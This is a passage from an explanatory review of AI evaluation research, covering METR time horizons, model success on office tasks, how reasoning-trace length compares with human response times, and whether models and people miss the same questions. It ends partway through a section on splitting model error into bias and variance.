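Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The new curves predicted success better than a version of METR's formula on all twelve measures, though the differences were often small compared with the uncertainty. Most of the gain came from systems of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons of 2 to 15 minutes lie in or near the flat stretch. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems because these systems solve most tasks of that length. If the flat stretch applies to them too, they would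 still fail about as often on a three-minute task as on a 25-minute one.

The flat stretch may be specific to METR's collection of tasks. The shortest tasks come from a separate set of single-step questions, and Kwa and colleagues had already noticed a jump in success between those and the tasks that take more than a minute. With only 228 tasks, the mix of topics at a given length can also shape the curve. But many everyday requests to a chatbot would take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time is a less useful predictor if it isn't informative in that range.

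### Tasks a model always or never solves

According to METR, a model's 50% chance of success on a two-hour task reflects both differences between tasks of that length and variation between attempts at the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its estimated horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

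METR usually makes six runs per task. If each run were an independent coin toss, all six would agree only 3% of the time, yet they agreed on about two-thirds of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across the whole collection, where all runs had the same result for 83% of the pairs of an AI system and a task. Their baseline model, in which success depends only on the system and how long the task takes humans, predicts about 60%.

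The extra agreement comes from features of the tasks that human completion time does not capture. A particular model can succeed at one task and fail at another even though both take a person two hours. The stated probability therefore mostly reflects the user's uncertainty about which kind of task they have, and much less the luck of a single run.

Results on the longest tasks are more mixed. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes 19 software tasks that METR estimates would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

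### Office work

The relationship between time and success is much weaker in ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) selected tasks that a language model could plausibly help with from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. They wrote concrete examples of 6,648 such tasks and had 41 language models respond to them. People with experience of the job in question estimated how long each task takes and rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that a manager would accept the response without edits.

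On average, 60% of responses reached that level. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27 (log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Starting from 60%, that lowers the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.14 and the success rate to 53%, a drop of about 7 percentage points.

On METR's tasks, a logistic curve with a β of 1 would fall from 60% to 13% over the same tenfold increase. Even the unusually flat curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would fall to about 28%.

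| Human time compared with a task at 60% | Office tasks | METR's formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | 72% | 99% |
| A tenth | 66% | 94% |
| The same | 60% | 60% |
| Ten times | 53% | 13% |
| A hundred times | 47% | 1.5% |

The slope also varied between job families. In about half of them, Mertens and colleagues found a clear decline: from a starting success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points. In the others, they could not distinguish the slope from zero. Average success ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69.0% on the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair work, so job family can predict success better than a tenfold difference in task length.

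The slope is probably flat partly because of the method. People estimated the times instead of measuring them, and errors in the estimates make any real relationship look weaker. Raters also differ in what they would accept. Pooling many models does not seem to be the main cause, because the slope was still only −0.32 among large models and about −0.27 among recent leading ones.

The tasks also differ in kind. Most of METR's long tasks require many actions that build on each other, so an early mistake can make the final program fail its test. A language model can write a report in one go whether a person would need one hour or ten, and a manager may accept a report with a weak paragraph. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over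 70%.

The curve fitted to this data implies that more than a quarter of responses would need edits even on tasks a hundred times shorter than average. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a response that needs edits is not necessarily wrong.

### Video and judgement

METR has also applied its method to other fields, including video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human completion time and AI success on these tasks, and that METR questioned whether a time horizon is a sound measure for them. This is consistent with the results on simple questions with images, where models misread pictures that people understand at a glance. Human completion time on video tasks also depends on the length of the clip, since a person needs at least ten minutes to watch a ten-minute clip, however easy the question about it is.

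Tasks that require judgement are another exception. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although the same generation of models can finish week-long programming tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the METR-style figures in this comparison were extrapolated from other benchmarks, and the companies may define tasks and success differently. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

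### Horizons without a reasoning trace

Most published time horizons describe models that can reason at length and use tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the model's horizon when it has to answer without a chain of thought. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, with plausible values ranging from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar horizon of 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems.

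The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks in the collection, leaving few failures for estimating the horizon. The collection also differs from METR's, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable. If they were, Astra's reported horizon of a working week with full reasoning would be 60 to 160 times as long as its horizon without a reasoning trace. Extended reasoning and tools would then account for most of the longer horizon.

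The same model can thus have very different horizons at different reasoning settings. Astra may be very likely to solve a problem that takes a person 45 minutes when it reasons at length, but its chance is probably below one half when it answers immediately. Products that choose the amount of reasoning automatically may not show users how much they are getting.

### What a user can infer from time alone

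How long a task takes depends on who does it. A task that takes an expert two hours in familiar software may take a contractor more than ten, and the contractor's time is the better one to compare with METR's figures. The time estimate is also likely to be inaccurate. If it is wrong by a factor of four, which is within the normal range even for METR's researchers, a predicted 50% chance of success could really be 20% or 80% on a logistic curve with a β of 1.

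If the two hours of work consist of many short items, such as customer comments to sort, the model's horizon helps predict success on each item, but not whether the whole set will be free of errors.

Within one kind of technical work, large differences in human completion time help predict whether a model will succeed. A model is much more likely to fail a programming task that takes a person two days than one that takes an hour, so a user with limited time should check the longer one first. The difference between 5 and 20 minutes has almost no predictive value. For text-based office work, knowing that a task takes 10 minutes instead of 100 should raise an estimated 60% chance of success only to about 66%, which is little reason to skip checking the output.

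The hardest thing to infer from a task's human completion time is whether the task is short enough for a model to complete reliably. METR does not report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and existing curves give widely different estimates. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's original formula would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes. A logistic curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's would put it at only about 20 seconds.

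## Human response times and the length of model reasoning

METR's time horizons relate how long a task takes people to whether a model succeeds at it. Several cognitive scientists have instead compared human response times with the length of a model's reasoning trace. If models write longer traces on questions that take people longer, their effort tracks human difficulty in at least one respect, though they may still make their errors on quite different questions.

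### Seven tasks

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, November 2025) compares people and reasoning models on the same problems. The published version covers seven tasks.

| Task | What the person or model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Work out a sum | 84 |
| Arithmetic in words | Work out a sum | 84 |
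| Syllogisms | Draw a logical conclusion | 32 |
| Logical consistency | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 |
| Relational reasoning | Combine statements about how things are ordered | 86 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge cause and effect in a short description | 144 |
| ARC | Infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one | 400 |

The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For models, they counted the tokens in the reasoning trace, because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. They then correlated the two measures across the items within each task.

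Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that human response times correlated with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 between the averages for the seven tasks. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

The correlation of 0.57 within a task leaves about two-thirds of the variation in trace length unexplained, so DeepSeek-R1 must often have written a long trace for an item that people answered fairly quickly. The correlation of 0.97 across tasks is much higher, but it is based on seven points, ranging from simple sums to grid puzzles. Almost any system that does more work on a grid puzzle than on a sum would get a high value.

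Question length may also explain some of the match, since Arthur found it to be closely related to human response time. If models also write more about longer questions, response time and reasoning length would rise together even among equally hard questions.

### Three letters and three replies

The journal, PNAS, published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from the original researchers.

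Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of the trace by running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at several effort settings and, in one condition, removing the trace. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. They argue that if long traces reflected human-like reasoning, shortening them should have reduced the model's accuracy. They also found, across 12 sums, that people were slower with two-digit numbers than with one-digit numbers, while the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

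The accuracy result shows that gpt-oss-120b rarely needed its trace on these tasks, but trace length could still be related to difficulty. Similarly, a person may take longer over a harder sum even if they would have got it right in a hurry.

Vankov and colleagues suggest that the correlation could also arise because models simply imitate their training data, in which harder problems have longer worked solutions. If so, trace length could still follow human response times on familiar kinds of problem, but there would be less reason to expect this on unfamiliar kinds, where a model has no such solutions to imitate.

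According to Hu and Wang, the critics had also pointed to the long traces that models write for trivial sums such as 2 + 2. The reply attributes these to a floor effect and maintains that trace length still grows with complexity. This is consistent with the behavior of QwQ-32B-Preview, which gave a long answer to 2 + 3 but wrote far more about competition problems. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, also reports that the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks but still overthinks some simple questions.

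In the second letter, Yueqing Hu objects that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without faithfully recording how it reaches the answer. Independent evidence supports this concern. In a study of open reasoning models described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), between 30% and 60% of the thinking steps had hardly any effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

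The original researchers replied that a trace can predict how long people take even if it isn't faithful. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is correct, so the two sides largely agree about the content of traces but disagree about how much their length means. If harder problems lead a model to write more, length can track human response times even when much of the text doesn't help solve the problem.

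In the third letter, Marin Dujmović compares people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer to make a longer journey, but this does not show that they move in the same way. The reply accepts that similar behaviour does not establish similar mechanisms, and calls the match an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. On this view, people and models may both spend more effort on problems that require it, even if their mechanisms differ.

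This objection matters most for predicting errors, because two systems that both take longer on harder problems may still go wrong in entirely different places. We would have good reason to expect people and models to make the same mistakes if they used the same methods.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu, who wrote the second letter, studied the question again with Tianhong Wang in May 2026. They ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort on six of the tasks, leaving out ARC. The match between trace length and human response time should have changed with the effort setting if it depended on how much a model reasons.

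Averaged over both models and all six tasks, the correlation between human response times and the length of model reasoning was about 0.51 within tasks and 0.89 across task averages at all three settings.

However, the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was practically the same at low and high effort. The differences were larger on tasks with longer traces, but still small in most cases. The correlation with human response times could therefore hardly have changed either. Hu and Wang acknowledge that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the manipulation failed, but then treat the small effect as a finding in its own right. They suggest that the setting is an upper limit on length, while training determines how many tokens the model uses on each question.

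This is plausible for easy questions, because their reasoning traces may be too short to reach any limit. It is less likely to hold for harder questions or for other models. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered simple symbolic questions much more reliably at high effort.

The statistical test was also inconclusive. The three Bayes factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, which means the data were a little over twice as likely if the setting made no difference as if it did. By the usual convention, a Bayes factor has to be below one-third to count as even moderate evidence of no difference. With only 12 pairs of correlations per comparison, the test was unlikely to produce one that low.

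The arithmetic results are more informative. Hu and Wang compared subtraction with addition, sums that need carrying with sums that don't, problems with three numbers with problems with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder kind. The 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that produced similar traces, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent comparisons would be. Still, such consistency would be surprising if trace length were unrelated to a problem's difficulty.

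Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, showed the same pattern, writing significantly more tokens for sums with carrying only when they were in digits. Vankov and colleagues may have missed the smaller effect of an extra digit because they looked at so few sums.

### Models trained to imitate traces

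Many smaller reasoning models learn to reason by reproducing traces written by a stronger model, a method known as distillation, rather than through trial and error. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models also match human response times. The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about someone who copies the way people walk in another city and forgets how to walk.

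| Models | Average correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six distilled models | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Six corresponding ordinary models | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The distilled models, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, matched human response times less well than the ordinary models, which were prompted to think step by step. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training by imitation, which gives every token the same weight, including filler, whereas reinforcement learning favours a long trace only when it leads to a correct answer. They conclude that human-like allocation of effort emerges from reinforcement learning.

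Their figures support the first half of this argument better than the second. Imitation seems to have weakened the match. But the ordinary models already had correlations of 0.53 and 0.56, not far below DeepSeek-R1's 0.64, so most of the match was present without extended reasoning.

Hu and colleagues also report that distilled models lengthen their output by a constant factor of about 2.44, whatever the complexity of the problem. This cannot explain the weaker match, because the researchers correlated the logarithms of trace length and response time. Multiplying every trace length by 2.44 adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The distilled models must have lengthened some traces much more than others, in a way that had little to do with human difficulty.

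Accuracy rose while the correlation between human response times and the length of model reasoning weakened. A model can therefore improve at a set of problems as its effort becomes less human-like, so the correlation does not show which of two models makes fewer mistakes.

### Successful and failed attempts at the same item

A correlation across items uses one typical time for each item, so it cannot show whether successful attempts at an item take longer than failed ones. If people spend an average of two minutes on a puzzle, those who solved it may have taken three minutes and those who gave up one minute, or the reverse.

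*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, June 2026) examined this using the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, together with the original human data. It separates difficulty registration (whether people and models spend longer on the same items) from deliberation allocation (how they distribute further work once an item proves difficult), which the earlier correlation combined. The data cover six open reasoning models and three tasks: ARC, intuitive reasoning and relational reasoning.

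On ARC, models tended to write longer traces for the grids that took people longer, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Wang also compared successful and failed attempts at the same item. The percentages below are derived from the coefficients in separate analyses of people and models.

| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model attempts, compared with failed ones |
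|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not statistically significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC, people who failed tended to finish sooner than people who solved the same grid, while models that failed tended to write more than models that solved it. The pattern was the same on intuitive reasoning tasks, although the difference among people could be due to chance. On relational reasoning tasks, successful attempts were longer for both people and models.

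A second analysis of relational reasoning, which combined people and models, found the opposite result for models, with failed attempts longer than successful ones. It assumes that an item that takes people 20% longer also makes a model's trace 20% longer. If hard items lengthen traces by more than that, the extra length can be mistaken for a link between length and failure. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to settle which analysis is right.

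Each model attempted each item only once, so the results compare different models, such as a failure by QwQ-32B and a success by DeepSeek-R1 on the same grid. They cannot show that a particular model writes more when it is about to fail, which would require repeated attempts by the same model.

The human data have a similar weakness because they do not identify the participants. The people who solved a grid may have been more careful or more motivated, and so might have spent longer on any grid. Part of their extra time went into filling in the answer. When Wang adjusted for the number of changes people made to the grid, the difference in time between successful and failed attempts shrank by about half.

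Wang suggests that people stop when further work no longer seems worthwhile, while models continue to treat another step as promising. Research on chess supports the claim about people. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million online games and found that players thought longer in positions where extra thought was more useful, and that this tendency was stronger in better players. But some people who failed ARC tasks had worked hard on them rather than stopping early. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79.

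The explanation remains a conjecture for models. A long failed trace may be wasted computation, or it may come from a policy of persisting that solves other items. Wang proposes running the same model many times on the same items with randomly chosen token limits, to measure how much further reasoning improves the chance of success.

The pattern may also differ in the leading commercial models, none of which was in the sample. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on the surgery exam questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right. The difference is in the same direction as in Wang's data, but the two medians come from different questions, so o3 may have been slower because the questions it got wrong were harder.

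### Similar effort, different errors

None of the correlations between response time and trace length take into account which answers are correct. If a model made all its errors on the items that people find easiest, but its trace lengths stayed the same, the correlations would not change.

De Varda and colleagues claimed, in a passage that Vankov and colleagues quote, that models resemble people in "which problems are solved correctly" as well as in effort. Some resemblance is unavoidable on most of these tasks because models and people are both usually right. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 made no more than about 26 errors on the 450 items outside ARC. It made none on the syllogisms or the logical consistency problems, which people got wrong about 15% of the time, so its results on those tasks cannot show whether its errors follow human difficulty.

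Relational and intuitive reasoning caused more errors, but people made the most mistakes on the relational problems, while all 14 models did worse on the intuitive ones. People got 28% of the relational problems and 18% of the intuitive ones wrong. The distilled models, for example, got an average of 13% of the relational problems and 33% of the intuitive ones wrong.

The gap is clearest on ARC. QwQ-32B's traces tended to be longer on grids that took people longer, but the model failed on 380 of the 400 grids. About ten people attempted each grid, and for at least 341 grids, at least one person found the solution.

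## Do people and reasoning models miss the same questions?

People and models can match in effort and still miss different questions. Several studies have given both the same questions and checked whether models more often miss the ones that more people miss. These studies mostly measure human difficulty by error rate, not by how hard people think a question is.

### Choosing the better explanation of a story

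Arthur compared accuracy as well as response times. Each of the 160 items gives the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with the performers having to make something "seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 items. Seven reasoning models and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, answered all 160.

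People answered 78.8% of items correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 89.4%, missing 17. People averaged 82.5% on the items R1 got right but 47.8% on those it missed, slightly worse than guessing. The other models showed a similar pattern. After adjustment for item length, the share of models that solved an item correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did.

Some of the shared errors may come from items whose official answer is debatable. The items' creators had people lightly edit an explanation to make it wrong, then kept the pairs that the language model BERT was worst at telling apart. If an edit left both explanations plausible, people would split about evenly between them, and models would often choose the "wrong" one.

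Shared errors are also hard for users to catch. Each item has only two options, so anyone who misses an item that R1 missed has chosen the same wrong answer. By Arthur's figures, an average participant who compared their answers with R1's would disagree on about 33 of the 160 items. R1 would be wrong on 8 of these and right on 25, and the participant would not notice its other 9 errors.

Arthur also ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at low and high reasoning effort. The reported percentages give the following numbers of errors.

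| Effort | Errors on the 52 items hardest for people | Errors on the other 108 items |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 4 |
| High | 16 | 6 |

More reasoning removed a third of the errors on the hardest items. Errors on the rest rose from 4 to 6, which could easily be chance. The model became more accurate, but a smaller share of its remaining errors were on items that people would also have struggled with.

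The link between people and models was weaker for trace length. The correlation between trace length and human response time, again adjusted for item length, was 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3. The difference between R1 and V3 was not statistically significant, so this experiment provides little evidence that training models in extended reasoning produces the match. GPT-OSS-120B, whose trace lengths followed human response times most closely, was the least accurate of the eight models.

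### Predicting what obfuscated code does

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reused an experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of 20 short functions. Each function came in its original form and in four obfuscated versions, which were written to be hard to read but do the same thing. These had meaningless names, misleading names, a disguised order of execution, or both meaningless names and a disguised order. Seven small models attempted every version 25 times, with a variety of prompts.

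| | Reasoning model | Accuracy, original code | Accuracy, both changes | Rank correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Yes | 63.8% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Yes | 45.0% | 33.0% | 0.36 |
| Phi-4 Mini | Yes | 6.0% | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 5.2% | 4.6% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 15.6% | 19.8% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | No | 9.4% | 12.2% | 0.10 |
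| CodeLlama 7B | No | 12.4% | 11.4% | 0.02 |
| Students | | 40.5% | 31.1% | |

Le and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have difficulty with the same tasks as people, while the other models don't. The contrast is clear, but the models also differ in size, developer and age, so reasoning may not be the cause. Two of the four reasoning models almost never succeeded. With the plain prompt, Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-0.6B solved nothing in any version, so their correlations depend on occasional successes with other prompts. A rank correlation uses only the order of the items, so a function that a model solves twice in 25 attempts ranks above one it never solves. Phi-4 Mini therefore has the highest correlation in the table, even though it would be useless for this task.

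The correlations for the two stronger models are more meaningful, though they may be too low. The students' percentages imply only six or seven answers per original function, so the estimates of human accuracy are noisy, which weakens any correlation.

Misleading names in the code lowered the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy by 12 points and SmolLM3's by 11, but the students' by only 2. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original code, though this group was small. A user who noticed the odd names but could still follow the code would have underestimated the risk of a model error.

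### Everyday cause and effect

More accurate models may match people less well. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models, most of them without extended reasoning, on 433 questions about everyday events. For example, if the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder? It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove.

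People answered 71% of the questions correctly on average, while Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best, answered 61% correctly. Across the 22 question types, Gemma's preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% but were less aligned with people because they avoided many common human mistakes. R1 still wrote longer traces on questions that more people missed, but the relationship was slight. Questions with traces twice as long had human accuracy at most about 2 percentage points lower.

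Participants tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. The errors also depended on details that should not matter. For example, 79% of people answered correctly when the question had coffee on the table instead of soup, but fewer than 1% did when it had stew.

This is a problem for using human error rates to predict what will surprise a user. Most people would presumably call the coffee and stew questions equally trivial. A model that solved the first and missed the second would match human errors almost perfectly but still baffle a user who knew both answers.

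### Dutch word puzzles

GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest model that can be compared with people question by question. Rik van Noord and Maurice Voors tested it in *The Shared Word* on 200 puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. "Advocaat", for instance, can mean a lawyer, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog, or the surname of a football coach. Three people answered each puzzle, including two who answered all 200, and 54.0% of the human answers were correct. The table shows accuracy for Sol and its sibling Luna, with reasoning off and at the maximum setting.

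| Correct human answers | Puzzles | Sol, off | Sol, maximum | Luna, off | Luna, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 46.5% | 72.5% | 34.9% | 63.2% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 63.5% | 90.4% | 44.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 75.8% | 93.4% | 59.1% | 82.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 87.4% | 95.3% | 72.2% | 93.3% |

Sol at its maximum setting solved most of the puzzles that all three people missed, but it still failed mostly on puzzles that people found hard. Its error rate was about six times as high on puzzles that none of the three people solved as on those that all three solved.

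Without reasoning, Sol's error rate was only about four times as high on the hardest group. For Luna, the ratio rose from 2.3 without reasoning to 5.5 with it. Extended reasoning therefore removed a larger share of the errors on easy puzzles than on the hardest ones. In the short-story test, reasoning helped GPT-OSS-20B only on the hardest items. Reasoning improved accuracy in both tests, but it did not consistently change how closely the remaining errors followed human difficulty.

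Vocabulary probably explains some of the overlap, since both people and models did better when the answer was a common word. But they failed in different ways. The best person who attempted every puzzle had 79 answers first marked wrong, and 47 of those were blanks. Sol had 28 wrong answers. It left 7 blank because it ran out of tokens, and 13 of the others were words that fit two of the three clues. Sol would therefore often give its user a plausible wrong word, whereas a person who is stuck usually knows it.

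### Where models and people diverge

In the Spelling Bee study by Tuck and Verma, the correlations were modest. Many of the words that people found easily and models missed contain doubled or repeated letters, such as "illicit", "annotation" and "momma". Length also affected models much more than people. People found 69% of words with seven or more letters, and their success rate on four-letter words was only 1.3 times as high. The models' success rates fell by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 71 from four-letter words to those with seven or more letters. A user could take a word's length into account, but would hardly expect a double "m" to make a word harder for a model.

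Reasoning helps models with some word puzzles but doesn't make them reliable. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested models on 201 Japanese riddles. Reasoning models solved 19% of them, and other models solved 9%. People attempted 120 of the riddles, and their scores followed a bell curve, while most of the models' scores clustered near the bottom.

Larger test collections also show a weak match. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models. These estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the questions' difficulty ratings. The ratings follow a scale for competition problems that language models can apply automatically, so some may not be human judgements. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared model difficulty with several human measures and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets.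 The number of reasoning steps and the length of the question correlated somewhat better with model difficulty on some datasets, which fits the evidence that long routine work is a separate source of errors.

Asking a model which questions people find hard is a poor substitute for human data. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty estimates correlated at 0.34 with actual human difficulty, lower than the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the human data.

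### Rankings of difficult sentences

One of the highest correlations comes from language comprehension. For *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant collected 5,380 human answers to questions about confusing sentences and their simpler counterparts, and gave the same questions to 31 models. Four of the seven kinds of confusing sentence were "garden paths", which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The question is whether the man hunted the deer, and the expected answer is no.

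When the researchers ranked the seven kinds by average accuracy, the order for OpenAI's o4-mini had a correlation of 0.93 with the order for people. But with only seven ranks, a random order would match that well about once in 300 tries, and o4-mini was the best of 31 models. The ranking also doesn't show which individual sentences a model gets wrong.

The testing conditions make human error rates hard to compare with those of models. People saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and then had five seconds to answer, while the models received the whole sentence at once. People were right on 28.3% of the confusing sentences. At low effort, GPT-5 scored 46.8% on garden paths and 93.7% on the three other kinds of confusing sentence. High effort raised its accuracy on garden paths by 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the kind.

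Amouyal and colleagues found that people did worse on confusing sentences than on simpler versions of them. Models of middling ability showed the same gap, but models that failed on both versions or got both right did not. GPT-5, for example, answered every question correctly on one kind of sentence that most people misunderstood.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

When a model gets nearly every item right, its errors vary too little to correlate strongly with human difficulty. Suppose a model attempts each item once, misses a share p of them, and makes all its errors on the items that are hardest for people. If no two items are equally hard, the rank correlation between difficulty and error is about √(3p(1 − p)), the highest value possible for that share of errors.

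| Items missed | Highest possible rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 3% | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.17 |

Human difficulty predicts the errors of all four models in this table equally well, but a ceiling effect makes their correlations range from 0.87 to 0.17. The formula gives the same limits for a model that succeeds on only 10%, 3% or 1% of items, which is a floor effect. Averaging many attempts per item can raise the limit, as it did for Phi-4 Mini.

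DeepSeek-R1 missed 10% of the questions about everyday events, so part of its weaker match with people may be a ceiling effect. (The limit is only approximate there, because Studdiford and Lupyan used percentages instead of ranks.) A much better new model can therefore have a lower correlation with people than an old one just because it makes fewer errors, even if those errors are no less human-like. Error rates for each level of human difficulty, as in the table of Dutch puzzles, are easier to interpret than correlations.

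The problem also affects researchers who use language models as stand-ins for students when developing exams. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that if the simulated students are too similar in ability, estimates of item difficulty become unreliable, especially for easy items, because nearly all the simulated students get them right.

### What a moderate correlation can hide

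Most correlations between individual models and people in these studies are between 0.3 and 0.5. A correlation in this range is weak evidence of how a model performs on easy items, as an example with two hypothetical models illustrates. Each model answers 100 items, ranked by human difficulty, and misses 20.

| | Errors on the 4 easiest items | Errors elsewhere | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
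| Model C | 4 | The 16 hardest items | 0.42 |
| Model D | 0 | 20, spread evenly over the harder half | 0.43 |

A user could trust model D on the entire easier half of the items, but model C fails on easy items that nobody would check. The correlations are nearly the same because each depends on the average difficulty of the missed items, so errors on hard items can offset a few errors on easy ones.

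Error rates on easier items were low but not zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, missed 4.7% of the Dutch puzzles that all three people had solved. GPT-OSS-20B, at high effort, missed 6 of the 108 short stories outside the hardest group (5.6%). The rate was 11% on the easiest questions in Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues had chosen partly because models failed them.

These groups also can't establish a safe region, because they are too small and three or four human answers per item are too coarse a measure of difficulty.

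## Do reasoning models fail the same way on repeated runs?

Asking a model the same question again exposes errors that vary between runs, but not errors that recur. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on which kind reasoning models make. One found that errors vary more between runs as reasoning gets longer. The other found that wrong answers match more often when a model reasons than when it doesn't.

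### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether highly capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They used a standard method from statistics to split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual runs scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both quantities added up over all questions:

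incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its average answer is correct and all its errors are deviations from that average.

Suppose a model's code passes an automatic test in 3 of 10 runs. The error is 0.7, the squared bias is 0.7² = 0.49 and the variance is 0.21, so the incoherence is 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.3.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a more complicated formula based on logarithms. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each run picks one option, the result is close to the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer divided by the number of wrong runs. If B is correct and a model answers C seven times, B twice and A once, three runs differ from C and eight are wrong, so the incoherence is about 0.38.

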